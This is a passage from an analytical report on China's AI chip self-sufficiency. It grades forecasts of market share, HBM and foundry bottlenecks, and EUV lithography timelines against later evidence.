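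According to Rhodium, Chinese companies advanced most in industries that needed a lot of capital, had large and often state-supported home demand, or had no global leader yet. Accelerators need a lot of capital, but Nvidia was well established before the boom began. Home demand for Chinese accelerators depended on Beijing, which could create a protected market by keeping Nvidia out.

### Forecasts for AI chips

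Analysts have forecast far more self-sufficiency in AI chips than in chips overall, and they have revised their figures often.

Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese suppliers had 33% of the country's AI GPU market in 2024 and forecast that they would have 76% by 2030, according to index.vn. On these figures, their sales would rise from $6 billion to $51 billion while the whole market grows to about $67 billion. In *China's AI Accelerators*, the bank forecast a 2030 share of 86%.

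Morgan Stanley has also revised its forecasts for the years before 2030. At one point it halved its revenue forecast for Chinese AI GPUs because so many of SMIC's chips were defective (Zafar, *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*). In December 2025 it raised its revenue forecasts for 2026 and 2027 and expected self-sufficiency to rise to 50% (Wallstreetcn, *Where are the opportunities for AI GPUs in China?*, 2025). It also expects Chinese chip supply to meet "core sovereignty needs" around 2028 (GMT8 Press, *China's wafer foundry capacity and chip supply will meet core sovereignty needs*), but that forecast is too vague to score because nobody outside the Chinese government can say which needs are core.

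*China's AI Accelerators* rates two of the Chinese designers that would benefit, Cambricon and Iluvatar, "overweight", which is advice to buy their shares. The bank's April 2026 report on the market carries the usual warning that the bank may have a conflict of interest (Morgan Stanley (2026)).

In summer 2025 the research firm Bernstein forecast that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market would fall from 66% in 2024 to 54% in 2025 (TipRanks' *Nvidia’s China AI Chip Market Share Will ‘Fall to 54%,’ Says Bernstein*). That December it forecast that Nvidia's share would fall to 8% in 2026, with Huawei at about 50% and AMD at about 12% (TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025)). Huawei and other Chinese suppliers would then hold about 80% of the market.

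TrendForce revised its forecast the most. On 9 December 2025, just after President Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, TrendForce's *China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025) projected that Chinese chips would have half the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026. TrendForce expected imports such as the H200 and AMD's MI325 to hold nearly 30%, according to I-Connect007. Eight months later, its *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) projected that Chinese chips would take nearly 90%.

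About half of the 40-point increase in the Chinese share would come from removing the H200 and similar imports. In the December forecast, Chinese suppliers had 50% of the market, those imports had 30%, and everything else had 20%. If the imports disappear and nothing else changes, the Chinese share becomes 50 ÷ 70, or 71%. The rest of the increase, from 71% to 90%, requires Chinese suppliers to sell more or other foreign suppliers to sell less.

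### Why the estimates run from 41% to 90%

Published estimates of the Chinese suppliers' share differ partly because they cover different years, and partly because they count different things.

| Forecaster or source | Year | Market | Chinese suppliers | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, April 2026 | 2025 | Accelerator cards shipped | 41% | 55% |
| Bernstein, December 2025 | 2025 | AI chips | – | 54% |
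| Bernstein, later estimate | 2025 | AI chips | – | about 40% |
| TrendForce, December 2025 | 2026 | High-end AI chips | about 50% | nearly 30%, with AMD |
| Bernstein, December 2025 | 2026 | AI chips | about 80% | 8% |
| TrendForce, August 2026 | 2026 | High-end AI chips | nearly 90% | – |

The lowest figure, from the market research firm IDC, is for 2025. Pan and Chen (2026) report that Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of the 4 million accelerator cards that went to Chinese customers that year. Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million, according to Tom's Hardware. Early in 2025 Nvidia could still sell the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for China to comply with American rules, so the full-year figure combines months of normal trade with months of almost none.

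IDC counts cards of every speed, while TrendForce counts only high-end chips, so TrendForce's result depends on which chips it classes as high-end. None of these estimates measures computing power.

Chips counted as "domestic" can also include Ascends built with foreign dies and memory. Shanghai's city government wants 70% of the chips in its data centres to be under Chinese control by 2027, but according to Jon Peddie Research that would include chips that Chinese companies design and do not manufacture. Beijing's city government wants full independence by the same year, and Guiyang, a centre for data storage, wants Chinese companies to supply 90% of the chips in new facilities (TrendForce's *China Accelerates AI Chip Independence Drive, Reportedly Aiming 70% Self-Sufficiency by 2027*).

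Estimates of past market share can change almost as much as forecasts. In December 2025, Bernstein put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market that year at 54%, but its estimate was about 40% in the later report that MarketScale's *Nvidia's China AI chip share is forecast to collapse* describes. Figures that look independent can also come from the same forecast. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA and AMD Could Fall to 10% of China AI Chip Market* gives Chinese chips around 90% of the market in 2026, but this may well be TrendForce's forecast again.

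### How a blockade raises self-sufficiency

Forecasters usually report the Chinese suppliers' share of the chips that companies buy. That can differ greatly from the share of the chips they want:

self-sufficiency = Chinese chips bought ÷ all chips bought

demand met = all chips bought ÷ all chips wanted

Suppose Chinese AI companies want 100 units of computing power, local suppliers can deliver 30 and the companies import the other 70. Self-sufficiency is 30%. If their government then lets in only 3 units from abroad, self-sufficiency rises to 30 ÷ 33, or 91%, but the companies have only a third of the computing power they want.

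Something like this happened to Nvidia, and both governments had a part in it.

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Stops sales of the H20 | – |
| Summer 2025 | Allows the H20 again in return for 15% of the revenue | Warns companies against using it |
| September 2025 | – | Bars large technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips |
| December 2025 | Agrees to sales of the H200 in return for a 25% cut | – |
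| January to May 2026 | Reviews applications one by one and approves about ten buyers | Requires its own approval for each purchase and lets almost nothing through |
| July and August 2026 | – | Offers limited imports for training, and admits about 10,000 H200s each for ByteDance and Tencent |

The US government collects its 25% through a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States, where the tariff applies, before sending them to China (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

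After December 2025 Beijing was the main obstacle to Nvidia's sales in China. Its economic planning agency considered each order separately, and as late as mid-July an American official told Congress that Nvidia had shipped only a very small quantity under the licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. The zero figure is wrong for 2025 as a whole, when IDC put Nvidia's share at 55%, but roughly right for the months when sales were blocked. Huang had spent months lobbying for permission to sell there, so a dramatic figure suited Nvidia's case.

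### Did Chinese chips catch up?

Some commentators took Beijing's ban of September 2025 as a sign that Chinese chips had become good enough for China to do without Nvidia's. Zhang Jianzhong, who runs the Chinese GPU designer Moore Threads, said when announcing a new chip that developers would no longer need to wait for advanced products from overseas (Tom's Hardware).

Chinese buyers have behaved as if Huawei's Ascend chips were not close substitutes for Nvidia's. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $0.9 million) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington still bans from sale to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Few customers would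 pay triple for a chip that Nvidia introduced years ago if they had a close substitute. General shortages of memory and servers may explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it.

In July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but urged them to use Chinese processors for inference. The officials evidently thought that domestic chips were ready for inference but not yet for the most demanding training. Tom's Hardware estimates that Chinese data-centre chips lag by five to ten years. Epoch AI's estimate of three to four years for Huawei is better supported, but both estimates put Chinese chips well short of parity.

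Forecasters who predicted that Nvidia would lose its share in China were right, but those who attributed the loss to the quality of Chinese chips were mostly wrong, because Nvidia lost the market when the American and Chinese governments closed it. Bernstein named both American restrictions and the rapid progress of Chinese rivals. The progress was real, and without it Beijing might not have dared to shut Nvidia out, since China's AI companies would have had no alternative.

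### The H200s in Hong Kong

Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed AI chips to China, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang briefly resigned, told investors on 17 November 2026 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. That was about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter. Kress said the company was no longer shipping the products and had no current plans to resume, but she gave no reason.

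About 600,000 H200s were stockpiled in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large imports. Regulators had told buyers to keep most of their H200 allowance there, although Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run the chips. The Chinese government is therefore leaving about 600,000 H100-equivalents of computing power unused, about two-thirds as much as Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

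Some of Nvidia's chips have reached China by other routes. Gioino (2026) reported in *Troubling and potentially telling* that in early December, after 11 hours of questioning in Congress, Huang admitted that some had ended up there but maintained that Nvidia had not known. Market estimates probably miss many of these chips, so Nvidia's share of the computing power in use in China is higher than its share of recorded sales.

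### Grades

| Forecast | Latest evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China 2025, as usually read: 70% of all chips by 2025 | About 18% | Failed |
| Roadmap of 2015: 49% of all chips in 2020 | About 16% | Failed |
| IC Insights, January 2021: 19.4% of all chips in 2025 | About 18.4% | Came true |
| Bernstein, summer 2025: Nvidia at 54% of China's AI chip market in 2025 | 55% of cards | Came true |
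| TrendForce, December 2025: Chinese chips at about 50% of the high-end market in 2026 | TrendForce now expects nearly 90% | Not yet due, probably far too low |
| Bernstein, December 2025: Nvidia at 8% in 2026 | Beijing has admitted few H200s | Not yet due, on course |
| Shanghai's target: 70% of data-centre chips by 2027 | – | Not yet due |
| Morgan Stanley: 76%, later 86%, of AI chips by 2030 | Already passed in 2026 on TrendForce's measure | Not yet due |
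| Morgan Stanley: "core sovereignty needs" met around 2028 | – | Too vague to score |
| Chip executives' goal: 80% of all chips by 2030 | About 18% in 2025 | Not yet due |

Bernstein's forecast for 2025 deserves only modest credit because half the year had passed when it appeared, but its forecast for 2026 was bolder. If Chinese suppliers do end the year at 90%, up from IDC's figure of 41%, Bernstein's implied 80% will score about 0.8 and TrendForce's 50% about 0.2. Bernstein would score higher because it expected Nvidia to stay shut out even with Washington's permission to sell.

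### How quickly Nvidia's share could return

A market share that depends on government permission can change faster than one that depends on factories. If Beijing released the H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong, they would account for about 41% of the computing power of that stockpile and Huawei's 2026 output combined. Morgan Stanley's forecasts for 2030 could then prove wrong even if Chinese suppliers sold everything they made.

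Nvidia may also regain share with weaker products. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the American rules. Their combined list price is over $35 billion, and the order equals three-quarters of the number of accelerator cards shipped to China in 2025. If Nvidia delivered the cards this year and Bernstein counted them, Bernstein's forecast of an 8% share for Nvidia in 2026 would be wrong, because 3 million cards would be 8% only of a market of more than 37 million. TrendForce probably doesn't count them in its high-end category. Nvidia's outlook assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China, which suggests that the company either records such cards under another heading or doesn't expect to deliver many soon.

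Washington could also close the market again. After Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, lawmakers urged Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop buyers from diverting legally exported chips to China, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026).

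## Forecasts about foundries, memory and lithography

Beijing could shut Nvidia out of the Chinese market within months, but replacing Nvidia's supply chain takes much longer. China needs a foundry that can print fine circuits, a source of HBM and, eventually, lithography machines that no foreign government can withhold. Forecasters have been fairly good at naming the step that would hold China back, but less good at judging how far it could get with old machines.

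### How concentrated each step is

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares. The index is 10,000 for a market with one supplier and 2,500 for a market with four equal suppliers. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for most steps of the AI supply chain. The accelerator row below uses the five largest designers' shipments in the last quarter of 2025.

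| Step | Leading suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge logic manufacturing | Taiwan, 92% | – |
| Accelerator design, by computing power | Nvidia, 65.5% | about 4,800 |
| HBM | Three firms, 100% | 4,174 |
| Chip design software | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 |

The Taiwan figure comes from research published in 2021, so it is older than the rest. The HBM figure is falling. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Those shares give an index of about 3,900.

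Packaging, leading-edge manufacturing and EUV lithography are therefore more concentrated than the accelerator market, but HBM and design software are not, at least when accelerators are measured by computing power. If Nvidia's share were 86%, the figure Akimitsu cites, the accelerator market would score at least 7,400.

The index counts competing suppliers as separate, which suits a buyer worried about prices. A government that wants to deny chips to another country cares whether all the suppliers will obey the same rules. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron compete for customers, but American export controls apply to the advanced HBM of all three, so for this purpose they are close to a single supplier. Akimitsu finds a similar contrast among developers of frontier AI models, who score about 500 when counted by organisation and over 5,000 when counted by country.

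### One set of suppliers for every designer

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all have TSMC make their leading designs and use high-bandwidth memory from the same three firms. If Google caught up, so that it and Nvidia each had 45% of the accelerator market and two other firms had 5% each, the concentration index for accelerators would fall from 4,800 to 4,100. The figures for packaging, memory and lithography would not change, and Washington and its allies could still stop shipments at any of those steps.

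The designers also compete for the same limited supply of HBM. Epoch AI assumes Nvidia takes 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028. Even Nvidia is running short. Early reports said its Rubin Ultra GPU would have one terabyte of memory, but more recent ones say Nvidia is considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes.

China also controls some chokepoints further up the supply chain. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need. Gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that a higher price would hardly matter, so Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing the supply entirely. Beijing required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. It also restricted rare earths, and Patel and colleagues report that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described renewed Nvidia sales to China as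 a concession to get rare earth shipments restarted.

### SMIC after the controls of October 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of chipmaking tools to Chinese factories that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. These numbers are names for generations of manufacturing and no longer measure any part of the chip. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area. The aim of the restrictions was to keep China at least a generation behind, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

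As a forecast of where SMIC would stop, the 14-nanometre line was wrong from the start. Analysts who took apart a bitcoin-mining chip in the summer of 2022 had already found that SMIC made it with a 7-nanometre process. In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. The next month Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told Congress that the government had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale.

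Raimondo was describing the evidence, which may have been thin at the time, but her remark would have badly misled anyone who used it to predict the next few years. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at what they called a conservative 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

The broader aim has been met so far. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin GPUs fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030, and SMIC to get no further than a process equivalent to 5 nanometres.

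### How older machines print finer circuits

SMIC has no EUV machines, because ASML has never sold one to a customer in China. It uses the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, whose light has a longer wavelength and so prints coarser patterns. The best DUV machines are called immersion machines because they hold a layer of very pure water that focuses the light further. They print features of the 28-nanometre generation in a single exposure, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). To go further, a foundry uses multipatterning:

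1. Engineers split the pattern for one layer of the chip across two or more masks, the stencils that carry the design. The lines on each mask are then far enough apart for the machine to print.
2. The machine prints the first mask, and the foundry etches those lines into the wafer and coats it again.
3. The machine prints the next mask in the gaps between the first lines.

TSMC also used DUV machines to make its first 7-nanometre chips, in 2018. But the method is expensive, because every extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the earlier ones. If each extra exposure spoiled 1% of the dies, 30 of them would spoil about 26%. With extra exposures, a foundry that cannot buy more machines processes fewer wafers and gets fewer working dies from each.

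SMIC could expand anyway because Chinese companies had stocked up on DUV lithography machines. China imported about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project's June 2026 paper *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

### Why memory limits the number of chips

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei's stock of processor dies from TSMC would run out within nine months. They also forecast that by the end of 2025 SMIC would be making enough dies that it was no longer the bottleneck, and that HBM would then limit production.

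An accelerator needs all its parts, so the scarcest one sets the total:

finished chips = the smaller of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Huawei's Ascend 910C takes two logic dies and eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM. China's stockpile of 13 million foreign stacks was therefore enough for about 1.6 million chips. For 2026, Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million stacks from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory. That is enough for 250,000 chips, which need only 500,000 dies. They expected about twenty times as many dies to be available, but the rest would be useless without memory.

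China could build up the stockpile because Washington gave notice. On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department announced controls on HBM more advanced than the HBM2E generation, and companies had until 31 December to comply. Samsung sold China about 7 million stacks that month, more than half of the 11.4 million it supplied in all.

The forecast that memory would become the bottleneck came true. Huawei designed one version of its 2026 chip around slower memory, which would make little sense if processor dies were the scarce part. Beijing also seemed to treat memory as the bottleneck in trade talks in 2025, when it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

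The nine-month forecast is harder to check because Huawei does not publish how many dies it has in stock. In Epoch AI's model, the stock runs out during 2026. The Ascend chips of 2024 and 2025 took about 2 million dies, and the 430,000 910Cs expected in 2026 need another 860,000. The total is close to the 2.9 million dies that Huawei got from TSMC, but SMIC made some of the dies in those chips, so part of the TSMC stock may have lasted beyond June 2026. A memory shortage would also slow Huawei's use of dies, so if the third forecast was right, the first was less likely to come true on time.

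Patel and colleagues also wrote that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's figure of 990,000 is too close to 1 million to show whether they were right.

### CXMT's attempt to make HBM

To make HBM, a manufacturer drills vertical holes through each memory die, fills them with metal, grinds the die down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, and stacks eight or more dies so that the holes line up. A fault in one layer can ruin the stack. If the manufacturer gets each of eight layers right 96% of the time, 72% of the stacks work. At 84% per layer, 25% do.

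On 28 October 2026 Reuters reported that only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E, the type that now earns most HBM revenue, met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT therefore gets roughly a third as much usable memory from the same number of wafers. In one test its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

CXMT is going ahead anyway, and at the time of the report it expected to begin limited production within two months. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had reported in August that the company was already making HBM3E in small quantities. Patel and colleagues had thought CXMT would probably be able to make HBM3E in 2026, so their forecast has partly come true.

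A company that discards three of every four HBM stacks it makes must have customers who badly need the rest. Reuters' sources say that HBM costs several times more than usual through unofficial channels, and that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese chip designers have raised their prices by 20–50% as memory became more expensive. This evidence that memory is the bottleneck doesn't depend on a count of the stockpile, as the production models of SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI do.

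Late news also casts doubt on Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese-made HBM would go into about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in 2026. Each chip has four stacks, so Chinese factories would have to deliver almost a million working stacks to Huawei alone. But Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet. Huawei sells HBM under its own name and has not said who makes it.

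### Huawei's share in 2028

Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei would make about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 with only Chinese HBM comes from multiplying two gaps:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
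| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory speed | 71 times | 32 times |

The first row assumes that CXMT raises its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later, and that Huawei gets about two-thirds of the output. That looks optimistic given CXMT's start. Huawei's share would be about 0.5% if CXMT produced half as much, and about 2% if it produced twice as much. Epoch AI also considered Huawei smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply. That would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausible, and would still leave Huawei at about 11%.

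The second row shows why more memory would help so little. Nvidia's chips do much more arithmetic with each gigabyte, and that advantage grows as TSMC moves to denser processes that SMIC cannot match without EUV. By 2028, HBM controls would therefore matter less and lithography controls more. Measured by memory speed, which often limits inference, Huawei would be less far behind, at about 3% of Nvidia's output.

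### When China might have its own EUV machines

Executives at ASML have said for years that China is far behind. In 2024 its chief executive suggested a gap of 10 to 15 years, and in April 2025 Christophe Fouquet, who runs the company, said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. Both statements leave unclear whether the gap would end with a first chip or with a factory full of machines. ASML also has investors to reassure, and its shares fell more than 7% in a day in July 2026 after a report that a Chinese company was producing immersion DUV machines.

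Other reports have predicted very fast progress. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James 2026) describes claims from March 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026. Nobody has confirmed either claim.

Reuters gave a more credible account in December 2025. A team that included former ASML engineers had finished a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen early that year, partly from salvaged parts of older ASML machines. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. James found in August 2026 that the prototype had still not made a working chip.

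Commercial production can begin many years after the first working chip. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers sold the first chips made with the technology in 2019. AI Futures Project uses this history to forecast when Chinese machines will make chips at commercial scale. One method takes the date when China began development and adds the time the whole industry needed. For EUV, that time was 23 years, from the founding of an American research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5-nanometre chips in 2020. China's effort began in 2015 or 2021, depending on what counts as a start, which gives 2038 or 2044. The other method finds the old ASML machine most similar to China's current one and adds the years ASML needed to get from that machine to commercial production.

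| Milestone at commercial scale | Whole industry's pace | ASML's pace from a similar machine |
|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometre chips from Chinese immersion DUV machines | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| 5-nanometre chips from Chinese EUV machines | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The two methods agree fairly well, but both rest on the history of one company, ASML, which had to invent technology that China can copy. ASML spent time trying xenon as its light source, for example, before it settled on tin droplets. China also has state money, engineers hired from ASML, and AI tools that could help with the millions of lines of code in each machine. If China needed only half the 12 to 14 years that ASML took to get from a comparable prototype to commercial production, it would get there in 2031 or 2032.

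Other facts point to a later date. The German company Zeiss, which supplies ASML's mirrors, makes its EUV parts in a subsidiary that works only for ASML. Even for some older kinds of lithography, Chinese producers supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings. AI Futures Project lists considerations on both sides and treats the late 2030s as a starting point that a forecaster should adjust.

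In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a light source for EUV machines with, by its own count, 90% Chinese components. It promised a commercial version in three to five years. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that output power and long-term stability remain major problems. Commercial machines use several hundred watts, and a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. The experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, thought that such announcements might be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless.

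### Chinese DUV machines in 2026

AI Futures Project's forecast for DUV seemed to fail within weeks. In late July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. ChinaTechNews presented this as a setback for analysts who had dismissed China's prospects. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology and reported that it had delivered its first five machines, which chip factories were testing for 28-nanometre production.

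The forecast was about making 7-nanometre chips at commercial scale, which these Chinese machines haven't done. They are slower and less reliable than ASML's, and some of their critical parts still come from Japan. The plan is to make about 20 in 2027, when ASML expects to make roughly 170 immersion machines. China imported about 45 DUV machines a year between 2021 and 2024, so even if the plan succeeds, it will make less than half as many in 2027 as it used to import each year.

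The news removes one reason for expecting a late date. AI Futures Project had noted that Chinese chipmakers showed little interest in domestic lithography machines. Toolmakers need data from production lines to improve their machines, and they will now get it from their first customers, SMIC, CXMT and the Chinese foundry Hua Hong. This makes a date in the early 2030s somewhat more plausible than it was in June.

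### Stacking logic to get around lithography

Huawei plans to stack layers of logic circuits, a design it calls LogicFolding. Two layers printed at 5 nanometres would fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as one layer. Signals would also travel shorter distances, which can make a chip faster and reduce its power use.

Huawei reports that partly stacking its 2026 phone processor increased density by 54%, to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, and cut power use by 41%. It plans to reach 292 million by 2030, when its first stacked Ascend chip is due, and 400 million in 2031, about the density of a 1.4-nanometre process. Epoch AI calculates that two layers could hold at most about 310 million, so the 2031 target probably requires a third layer or a denser design.

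An AI accelerator is much harder to stack than a phone chip because its dies are so much larger. If defects are spread evenly, the share of good dies falls exponentially with area:

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × area)

Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. If the manufacturer bonds two dies without testing them first, about half of the small stacks work but only 1–2% of the large ones do. Testing first would avoid much of this loss, but the bonding technique depends mainly on machines that join whole wafers, so the bad dies can't be removed beforehand. Huawei can use smaller dies, as it already has in the Ascend 950. Heat is also a problem, since a phone chip draws about 10 watts and an accelerator draws hundreds.

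Export controls do little to stop the first step, because the machines that bond two layers are mostly outside the controls. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. The Chinese company YMTC already uses similar bonding in flash memory. The controls do cover some of the tools that Huawei would need for three or more layers.

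If the plan works, Huawei's phone chips could match the density of TSMC's best single-layer processes until 2030, but its accelerators would fall further behind. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's stacked GPUs will have over 500 million transistors per square millimetre in 2028, compared with 137 million for that year's Ascend.

### Grades

| Made | Forecast | Latest evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
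| September 2023 | Raimondo: no evidence of 7-nanometre chips at scale | SMIC at 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 | Too vague to score |
| 2024 | ASML: China 10 to 15 years behind | – | Too vague to score |
| March 2025 | Press reports: Huawei begins EUV trial production in 2025 | Prototype had made no chips | Failed |
| March 2025 | Press reports: EUV mass production in 2026 | No chips by August | Not yet due, almost certain to miss |
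| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues: TSMC dies gone within nine months | Epoch AI's model has them running out in 2026 | Came true at least in part |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues: SMIC no longer the bottleneck by the end of 2025 | Memory limits output in 2026 | Came true |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues: under 1 million Ascends in 2026 without foreign HBM | About 990,000 | Not yet due, too close to call |
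| December 2025 | Chinese government's target, via Reuters: working EUV chips by 2028 | None yet | Not yet due |
| March 2026 | Patel: fully Chinese DUV machines by 2030 | Some parts still Japanese | Not yet due |
| March 2026 | Patel: "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030 | Prototype exists | Too vague to score |
| June 2026 | AI Futures Project: commercial DUV in the mid-2030s, EUV in the late 2030s | Five DUV machines in testing | Not yet due |
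| 2026 | Huawei: first stacked Ascend in 2030 | Phone chip stacked in 2026 | Not yet due |

The March 2026 EUV forecast is too vague because ASML had machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019. A Chinese prototype that makes a few chips in 2030 and one that is a year from mass production would both fit that label.

It may soon become clear who makes Huawei's HBM. Huawei planned to release the Ascend 950DT in the last quarter of 2026. Once outside engineers can take one apart, they may be able to identify its memory, as they did with the 910C.

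## What the six cases have in common and where they differ

The table lists every forecast in the six cases that was precise enough to grade and whose date has passed. AMD's five forecasts for 2024 share a row.

| Forecaster | Made | Claim | Due | Outcome | Grade | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | 2015 | 70% self-sufficiency in chips, as usually read | 2025 | About 18% | Failed | Wanted investment in industry |
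| Chinese government advisers | 2015 | Chinese output at 49% of chip demand | 2020 | About 16% | Failed | Wanted investment in industry |
| Intel | 2016 | AI training 100 times faster | 2020 | Intel dropped the chip | Failed | Sells chips |
| IC Insights | January 2021 | 19.4% of China's chips made there | 2025 | 18.4% | Came true | Sells market data |
| Graphcore | March 2022 | A computer for models with 500 trillion parameters | 2024 | Never delivered | Failed | Sells chips |
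| Intel | July 2023, January 2024 | Gaudi deals worth over $1 billion, then $2 billion (hedged) | 2024 | Under $500 million | Failed | Sells chips |
| AMD | October 2023 to October 2024 | Accelerator revenue over $2 billion, raised in steps to $5 billion | 2024 | Just over $5 billion | Came true | Sells chips |
| Intel | April 2024 | Gaudi revenue over $500 million | 2024 | Abandoned in October | Failed | Sells chips |
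| Groq | Early 2025 | Revenue over $2 billion | 2025 | Cut to about $500 million | Failed | Sought investors |
| Press reports | March 2025 | Huawei starts EUV trial production | 2025 | No chips | Failed | Unknown |
| Kessler | June 2025 | At most 200,000 Ascends | 2025 | About 800,000 | Failed | Ran the export controls |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | June 2025 | 300,000–400,000 Ascends | 2025 | About 800,000 | Failed | Unknown |
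| Nvidia | 2025 | 1 million Ascends | 2025 | About 800,000 | In part | Wanted to sell to China |
| Bernstein | Summer 2025 | Nvidia at 54% of China's AI chip market | 2025 | 55% | Came true | Advises investors |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 805,000 Ascends | 2025 | About 800,000 | Came true | Sells research |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | SMIC no longer Huawei's bottleneck | End of 2025 | Memory was | Came true | Sells research |
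| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | Huawei's TSMC dies run out | June 2026 | Probably during 2026 | At least in part | Sells research |
| Huawei | September 2025 | Ascend 950PR on sale | Early 2026 | On time | Came true | Sells chips |
| AMD | November 2025 | Helios racks ship | Third quarter of 2026 | On time | Came true | Sells chips |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 Ascends | 2025 | About 800,000 | Failed | Helped design the controls |
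| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 Ascends, about 5% of Nvidia's computing power | 2025 | About 800,000, and 4.5% late in the year | Came true | Helped design the controls |
| AMD | By mid-2026 | Matches Nvidia's automated network tests | July 2026 | 0% of Nvidia's coverage | Failed | Sells chips |

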